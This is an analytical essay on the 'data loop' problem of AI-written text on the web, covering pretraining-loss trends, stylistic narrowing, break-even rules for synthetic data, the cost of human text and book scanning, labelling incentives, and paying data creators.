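If AI text on the web were seriously harming new models, the harm might show up in their pretraining loss. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposes the loss as a shared measure of progress that could help developers agree on safety limits. The loss is useful for studying the data loop because it excludes gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later and can hide weaknesses in pretraining.

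The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since dropped below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

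Contaminated data does not easily explain the slow period, because progress sped up in 2026, when the web contained even more AI text. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and AI text spread across the web during those years. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw offers a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once.

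The exact shape of the curve is uncertain. The test set is small, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a curve for Anthropic's models that also falls over time. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), oaoage's Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, explains that the two companies' values are not comparable because each measures loss on its own code.

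These records are strong evidence against a general breakdown in pretraining. AI text could still be doing some damage that better methods and more computing power outweigh. OpenAI tested its models on its own code, so those results cannot show whether the models are losing rare facts or styles of prose.

Even a test on ordinary text could miss such losses. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a test concern rare facts, and that a new model assigns each of them 63% less probability than the old model did. This would raise the average loss by only 0.01. At the rate of improvement in 2026, gains elsewhere would cancel that rise in just over three weeks.

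### Looking for lost variety

Benchmarks also show little sign of harm. Patel and Han trained small models with data collections and training methods from different years between 2019 and 2025, and tested them on ten mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. At the largest scale they tried, newer data cut the computing power needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, while newer training methods alone cut it by a factor of 3.7. But the newer collections were also larger and better filtered, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of newer web pages. Patel and Han also did not study synthetic data.

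Myakala and colleagues tested contamination more directly by fine-tuning a model on contaminated text, and found no loss of accuracy they could attribute to the contamination. Removing suspicious text became risky once they removed a larger share of the text than was synthetic. The test was small, and the synthetic text came from only one generation of models.

There is more evidence of narrowing in the web's text itself. Dolezal and colleagues found signs that the growth of AI text reduces the variety of meaning online. Bestvater and colleagues tracked habits of style on pages published since ChatGPT's release:

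| Uses per 10,000 words | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 4.2 | 11.2 |
| Commas before the last item in a list | 34.0 | 42.6 | 55.5 |
| Words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" | 11.9 | 21.4 | 26.0 |
| Contrasts such as "it's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

The first column is the least certain, because few pages in the early 2023 crawls could have been published after ChatGPT's release. But all four habits were more common in 2026 than in late 2023. Training data drawn from newer pages would therefore contain these habits more often, and a model trained on it might reproduce them in text that ends up on the web.

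A feedback loop could make prose more uniform in this way, but the trend does not show that it has. People using the same few chatbots would produce the same trend even if no model ever trained on the results. Vu and colleagues cite research in which many language models gave similar answers to creative tasks, but that similarity also has other possible causes, including overlapping human data and similar fine-tuning.

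A direct test would be to train identical models on equal amounts of web text from before and after ChatGPT's release, with the same filters and the same mix of sites and subjects. Researchers could then compare the models' knowledge of rare facts and range of writing styles. Removing detected AI text from one copy of the newer data would help separate the effect of AI text from other changes in the web.

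## What synthetic data costs and when it pays

Synthetic data can improve a model and still not be worth its cost, because the same money might improve the model more if spent on longer training, repeating existing text or human writing. For a large model, generating text costs little compared with training on it, so a small gain in training efficiency can cover the cost. A small model needs a much larger gain. Purchased human text costs very roughly a thousand times as much per token as the cheapest rephrased web text, so buying it makes sense mainly for information that a generator can't supply.

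### How much human text exists

The best-known estimate of how much text the web holds comes from the research group Epoch AI, in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024). They started from Google's index, about 250 billion pages, and the average text on a page, about 7,000 bytes. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, they estimated that the indexed web held 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl alone held about 130 trillion.

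They then adjusted for quality and repetition. They judged that developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text without hurting performance, and that training on the same text several times is as useful as having three to five times as much text. At the middle of both ranges, about 100 trillion of the 510 trillion tokens are usable, and repeating them is equivalent to having about 400 trillion. A 2024 summary of the work puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion. Both totals include the benefit of repetition, so the amount of distinct, usable text is several times smaller.

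Training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year, and the largest had about 10 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues forecast that developers would be using the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. They expected this to happen about a year earlier if developers trained models on much more text than is compute-optimal.

At that growth rate, the largest training sets would have reached about 58 trillion tokens by 2026. The open models whose developers published figures in 2025 and 2026 mostly trained on well below that, 15 to 30 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic. The leading closed developers don't publish their figures, so the forecast remains hard to check. The estimate of the stock has changed little in public discussion. *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue's essay calling for a vast data-collection project, still puts useful public text at about 300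 trillion tokens.

Other sources would not postpone the shortage for long. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that private messages and closed social networks would raise the raw stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens but delay the shortage by only a year and a half, because demand grows exponentially. Using private messages would seriously violate people's privacy. Villalobos and colleagues put the world's images at the equivalent of 300 trillion text tokens and its video at 1,350 trillion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions sensor data that could add 100,000 trillion tokens a year, but warns that relevance is a problem, since a video frame carries less meaning than a paragraph.

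### A break-even rule

Computing cost depends mainly on the number of arithmetic operations. Training a model with N parameters takes about 6N operations per token: about 2N to make the prediction and 4N to calculate how to change the parameters. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses this approximation. A generator with G parameters only makes predictions, so it needs about 2G operations per token. A rephraser must also read its source. If it reads r tokens for every token it writes, each written token takes about 2G(1 + r) operations.

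Suppose that a model reaches a certain test loss after D tokens when a share φ of them is synthetic, and after s · D tokens when all the text is natural. The number s is the speed-up. The two options cost

with synthetic data: 6N · D + φD · 2G(1 + r)

with natural text only: 6N · s · D

Generation therefore pays if

φ · 2G(1 + r) < 6N(s − 1)

which is the same as

s > 1 + φG(1 + r) / (3N)

The table shows the speed-up a developer needs to break even if a third of the training data is synthetic and the generator reads one token for each token it writes.

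| Generator | Trained model: 1 billion parameters | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 1.38 | 1.04 | 1.004 |
| 7 billion | 2.56 | 1.16 | 1.02 |
| 70 billion | 16.6 | 2.56 | 1.16 |

The speed-up needed to break even depends only on the ratio of the generator's size to that of the model it helps to train. When the two are the same size, the threshold is 1.22. Kang and colleagues reported speed-ups of 5 to 10 for rephrased text. If operations were all that counted, those gains would easily justify using their 7-billion-parameter generator, even to train a model with a billion parameters.

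The rule also assumes that developers can get more natural text for free. Developers who have run out of web text cannot train on s times as much of it, so they have to compare synthetic data with repeating the text they already have or paying for more.

### Slow generation, rejected samples and reuse

Counting operations understates the cost of generation. During training, a processor handles all the tokens of a document at once, but generation produces them one at a time, and the processor spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory.

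Niklaus and colleagues report that a generator with 1.7 billion parameters wrote the 486 billion tokens of FinePhrase, an open dataset of rephrased web pages, in about 14,700 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s. If the generator read as many tokens as it wrote, it performed about 3.3 × 10²¹ operations. An H100 can in principle perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at full speed the job would have taken about 920 processor-hours. It ran at about 6% of full speed, whereas training runs commonly reach about 40%, so an operation took about six times as much processor time in generation as it commonly does in training. The gap would be smaller if the source pages were longer than the rewrites.

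The rule's assumption that compute rises in proportion to the generator's size is more accurate. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, took about 352,000 processor-hours to generate REWIRE, an earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens. It was 41 times the size of FinePhrase's generator and wrote about one-thirtieth as many tokens per hour.

A fuller rule adds three numbers. Let h be the extra cost of a generating operation, a the share of generated tokens that survives filtering, and m the number of models that train on the dataset. Generation then pays if

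s > 1 + h · φG(1 + r) / (3N · a · m)

The next table keeps the 7-billion-parameter generator, the synthetic share of one third and r = 1.

| Conditions | Trained model: 1 billion parameters | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations only | 2.56 | 1.16 | 1.02 |
| Generation six times less efficient | 10.3 | 1.9 | 1.09 |
| Also, half the output rejected | 19.7 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Also, 99% of the output rejected | 934 | 94 | 10.3 |
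| Six times less efficient, nothing rejected, ten models trained | 1.9 | 1.09 | 1.01 |

With realistic efficiency, Kang and colleagues' speed-ups would probably not save enough to cover the cost of generating data for a single billion-parameter model. They could if several models used the data, as when a developer trains a family of models or publishes the dataset. For a 100-billion-parameter model, a 10% speed-up is enough even if no other model uses the data.

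The row with 99% rejected describes difficult problems that a generator rarely solves. Running the verifier would add to the cost. The relevant comparison is with paying experts to write solutions, since ordinary web text contains few of them. For a small model, no speed-up over web text is likely to justify the expense.

Research on synthetic data is expensive for the same reason. In Niklaus and colleagues' comparisons, each combination of generator and prompt took from 8 processor-days to over 15 processor-months. Training the 1.2-billion-parameter test model would take about 4 processor-days at 40% efficiency. Generators with 12 or 27 billion parameters took five to ten times as long as small ones and usually produced worse training data.

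Cheaper hardware lowers the cost of training and generation together, so by itself it does not change the threshold. According to *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), the price of computation falls by about 30% a year for 16-bit arithmetic and 41% for lower-precision arithmetic. If developers generate at the lower precision but keep training at 16 bits, generation becomes about 16% cheaper relative to training each year.

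### Repeating the data instead

Repetition needs no generator. Its disadvantage is that each pass over the same text teaches the model less. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured repetition and paraphrasing on the same scale by extending the usual scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + η · D′)^β

D is the number of fresh tokens, D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased ones, and η is the value of one of these extra tokens relative to a fresh one. As D′ grows, η falls, so the total contribution, η · D′, approaches a ceiling of R* · D. If R* is 4, even unlimited repetition adds no more than 4D fresh tokens would.

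The team trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh tokens. A 1.7-billion-parameter model paraphrased each document up to 16 times, as questions, maths problems, tables or encyclopaedia-style text. The ceiling R* fell as model size increased for both methods, but much faster for paraphrasing. The table shows the fitted formula's results for models with 20 fresh tokens per parameter.

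| Trained model | Ceiling for repetition | Ceiling for paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million parameters | 14 | 35 |
| 600 million | 4 | 0.7 |
| 3 billion (extrapolated) | 2 | 0.09 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 0.03 |

This result undercuts the break-even rule in the case where it most favours paraphrasing, when the trained model is large and paraphrasing is therefore cheap relative to training. According to Qin and colleagues, paraphrasing adds almost nothing to large models and most to small ones, for which generation is relatively expensive. They also left the cost of generation out of their comparison, so repetition's financial advantage is larger than the table suggests.

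But the last two rows extrapolate to models 5 and 12 times the size of the largest one in the experiment, and other work suggests the opposite. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* reports that, for models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters, rewriting text yielded 3.4 to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repeating it. "Effective tokens" are the amount of fresh text that would give the same benchmark score in one pass.

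Those models had only a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of text. Scarcity favours paraphrasing in Qin and colleagues' formula too. At two tokens per parameter, the formula gives ceilings of about 40 for paraphrasing and 12 for repetition in a 400-million-parameter model. For a 2-billion-parameter model, it gives 5 and 6, which would make repetition slightly better. Scarcity therefore explains only part of the disagreement.

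The quality of the rewriting may explain more. Before reinforcement learning, only 35% of the generator's question-and-answer rewrites were faithful to the source; afterwards, 96% were. In the main experiment, the full method closed 79% of the gap between repetition and fresh text, compared with 39% for the same prompts without reinforcement learning. Qin and colleagues used an off-the-shelf generator, so a better one might raise the limit they found for paraphrasing. But the improvement takes more computing power. The 400-million-parameter model trained on 48 billion tokens with rewriting, whereas repetition stopped helping after 10.9 billion.

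Repetition also works better with suitable settings. Xu and colleagues trained a 257-million-parameter model repeatedly on 100 million tokens. They reduced its test loss from 3.88 to 3.42 by retuning the training settings and using much stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps the parameters small. Randomly masking some of the input words helped further, about as much as having 1.3 times the distinct text. Any study that compares synthetic data with repetition at ordinary settings will therefore overstate the benefit of synthetic data.

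They also found that a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones. The standard scaling law does not include this effect, because it adds separate penalties for model size and dataset size. Speed-ups measured on small models with plenty of data are therefore a poor guide to what a large model gains when data is scarce.

### The price of human text

Villalobos and colleagues considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, or about 88 trillion tokens. That is roughly as much text as Common Crawl holds, but the wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars, which is too expensive for general pretraining.

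The table compares this with other sources. It assumes that an H100 costs $3 an hour, that a used book costs $10 and contains 80,000 words, and that the writers' wages total $200 billion.

| Source of text | Approximate cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| FinePhrase, rewritten by a model with 1.7 billion parameters | $0.09 |
| REWIRE, rewritten by a model with 70 billion parameters | $2.60 |
| Used books, before the cost of scanning | $100 |
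| New writing by paid typists | $2,300 |

At the same hourly price, training a 100-billion-parameter model on a million tokens costs about $1.30. Training on rephrased text therefore usually costs more than producing it, but bought text costs more to buy than to train on. Buying books makes sense if each token is worth many times as much as a token of web text, or if the developer can use the books for many models.

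Licences are harder to price because most contracts are secret. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026; "generators" are the people who produce data) collects 73 publicly known deals. Only 16 disclosed an amount, totalling about $677 million. Google pays the discussion site Reddit $60 million a year, and the publisher News Corp agreed to about $250 million over five years.

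The $60 million Google pays for Reddit's data would buy about 660 trillion synthetic tokens made with FinePhrase's method, more than twice Epoch's estimate of all effective public text. Google is evidently paying for new information rather than volume. Reddit's users write about new products, events and problems, and a generator can rephrase their posts only after they are written.

Spending has since moved towards experts who write difficult tasks and solutions. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue estimates that developers pay outside data suppliers about $7 billion a year and expects this to exceed $100 billion by 2030. The forecast assumes that developers will spend a significant fraction of their computing budgets on data, because much useful knowledge was never published. Better training methods can't recover facts that nobody recorded. That is a good reason to expect some growth, but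 it doesn't establish a fourteenfold increase, and the figures are one commentator's estimates.

### Buying and scanning books

Books are the clearest case of developers paying for human text in bulk. Court records made public in 2025 showed that Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the originals away. *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies* (Sataua, 2026) recounts a federal judge's ruling that training on legally purchased books was fair use. A settlement resolved separate claims that Anthropic had downloaded books from pirate libraries.

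In 2026 the technology news site 404 Media found a second large buyer of books. For *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, its reporters hid a tracking device in a shipment and followed it to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas, where employees said they cut up and scanned books all day. The order was for around 1,000 books, according to the software developer Willison (2026).

The evidence about other buyers is weaker. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are reportedly shredding millions of books to train models* describes a bookseller whose weekly sales rose from about 20 books to several hundred after April 2026, but notes there is no concrete proof of who was buying. A Dutch dealer received a request for 3,001 titles from a company called 2077AI, which did not answer Sataua's questions about why it wanted them.

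The idea that developers want old books because they contain no AI text comes largely from a seller. The book database company ISBNdb advertised printed books to AI developers on this basis, 404 Media reported in *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books*. Nine days later ISBNdb withdrew the offer, denied that it had ever bought, scanned or sold a book for AI training, and called the pages a "test of market interest", 404 Media wrote. Buyers have other reasons to want books, including careful editing, specialist content and a favourable court ruling. Most titles on the Dutch list were academic works from 2020 and 2021, which predate ChatGPT but are still recent. Anthropic told Sataua that it does not acquire or destroy rare or antiquarian books.

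Books can't make up for a general shortage of text. A million books contain about 100 billion tokens at the length assumed above, or half a percent of a 20-trillion-token training set. They can still be valuable for subjects the web covers badly, which are also the subjects on which a generator is least likely to be reliable.

### Did early collectors gain an advantage?

Developers who collected public web pages before AI-written ones became common have the advantage Shumailov and colleagues expected, but it is limited, because Common Crawl has kept its old snapshots and anyone can download them. A company founded in 2026 can still train on the web of 2021, and printed books from before 2022 remain on sale.

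Early collectors have copies of pages that have since disappeared or that their owners now charge for. But old collections lose value over time because they contain nothing about later events, software or research. To cover those, early and late collectors have to sort through the same mixture of human and AI text.

Collecting early could also be expensive. Anthropic settled a case over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese account of the book trade. The company spent far less, tens of millions of dollars according to the same article, on buying and scanning books legally.

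Exclusive data probably gives a more lasting advantage than early data. willdepue argues that leading models were similar because they trained on much the same internet, and that they will diverge as companies commission private datasets. This favours companies that can pay experts and that have many users, whose requests reveal what the models can't yet do. Synthetic data can weaken the advantage, because a competitor may be able to train on the output of a model that learned from the private data.

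### Who would label AI text?

Labels marking AI text would help every developer who collects web pages, because a mix of real and synthetic data is far more useful when they can tell which samples are real, as in Turgeman and Tirer's simple setting. Developers could keep the useful AI text and give it a suitable weight instead of deleting it all.

A company that labels its output as AI-generated bears the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose that labelling costs a company $10 million a year, mostly from losing customers who prefer unlabelled text, and saves each of five developers, including itself, $4 million a year in filtering. The total benefit is $20 million, but the company loses $6 million. If all five are in the same position, none will label voluntarily, although each would gain $10 million if they all did.

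A company can also protect itself without helping its competitors. It can keep a private record of its output, or add a watermark that only it can read, as Google did with its translations. Either method lets the company remove its own output from its training data, but not the output of other companies' models. Common standards or legal requirements for labelling could solve the problem for large companies. They would work less well for models with downloadable weights, whose users can switch the labelling off, and for text that people edit before publishing.

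The value of such rules would depend on how much damage unlabelled text does. Pretraining records show no general breakdown so far, so preserving rare knowledge and variety of style is a stronger reason for labelling.

### Paying the people who produce data

Jia and colleagues argue that the current market will eventually reduce the supply of good data. Platforms and publishers sell large collections of writing, and the people who wrote it usually receive nothing. Only six of the 73 deals mention sharing revenue with the writers, and the only public figure for such a payment is $2,500. Reddit had $203 million in data licences by early 2024 and passed none of it on to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

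The paper concludes that creators' royalties round to zero. That is true of the disclosed amounts, but 57 of the deals have no disclosed amount, so the total is unknown. Some publishers also pay their writers salaries, which a list of royalties would not include.

Jia and colleagues blame three connected faults. First, datasets lose the record of who made their contents. Of the more than 1,800 datasets in one analysis they cite, over 70% lacked licence information. Second, individual writers have little bargaining power against large platforms. Third, buyers usually pay a fixed sum before anyone knows how useful the data will be. They propose an exchange that matches datasets to training tasks, tracks their use and pays contributors according to the data's value. A buyer would estimate that value by training small models on samples of the data and extrapolating the improvement to a large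 model.

That last step is doubtful. In Qin and colleagues' results, paraphrased text was worth more than repetition to the smallest models and much less to slightly larger ones, so a price based on small trials could be badly wrong for the model the buyer intends to train. Tracking is also difficult, because a rephrased page may carry a writer's facts into a dataset without any of their words.

Jia and colleagues offer no measurements to support their prediction that unpaid writers will stop writing. People posted on forums for decades without payment from AI companies. Paying for existing posts would be fairer to the people who wrote them, but it would produce more text only if it led people to expect payment for future work. The economic argument is stronger for specialists and news organisations, which have costs to cover and can refuse to supply new material. They keep some bargaining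 power even when rephrasing is cheap, because someone has to gather the facts before a model can rewrite a report.
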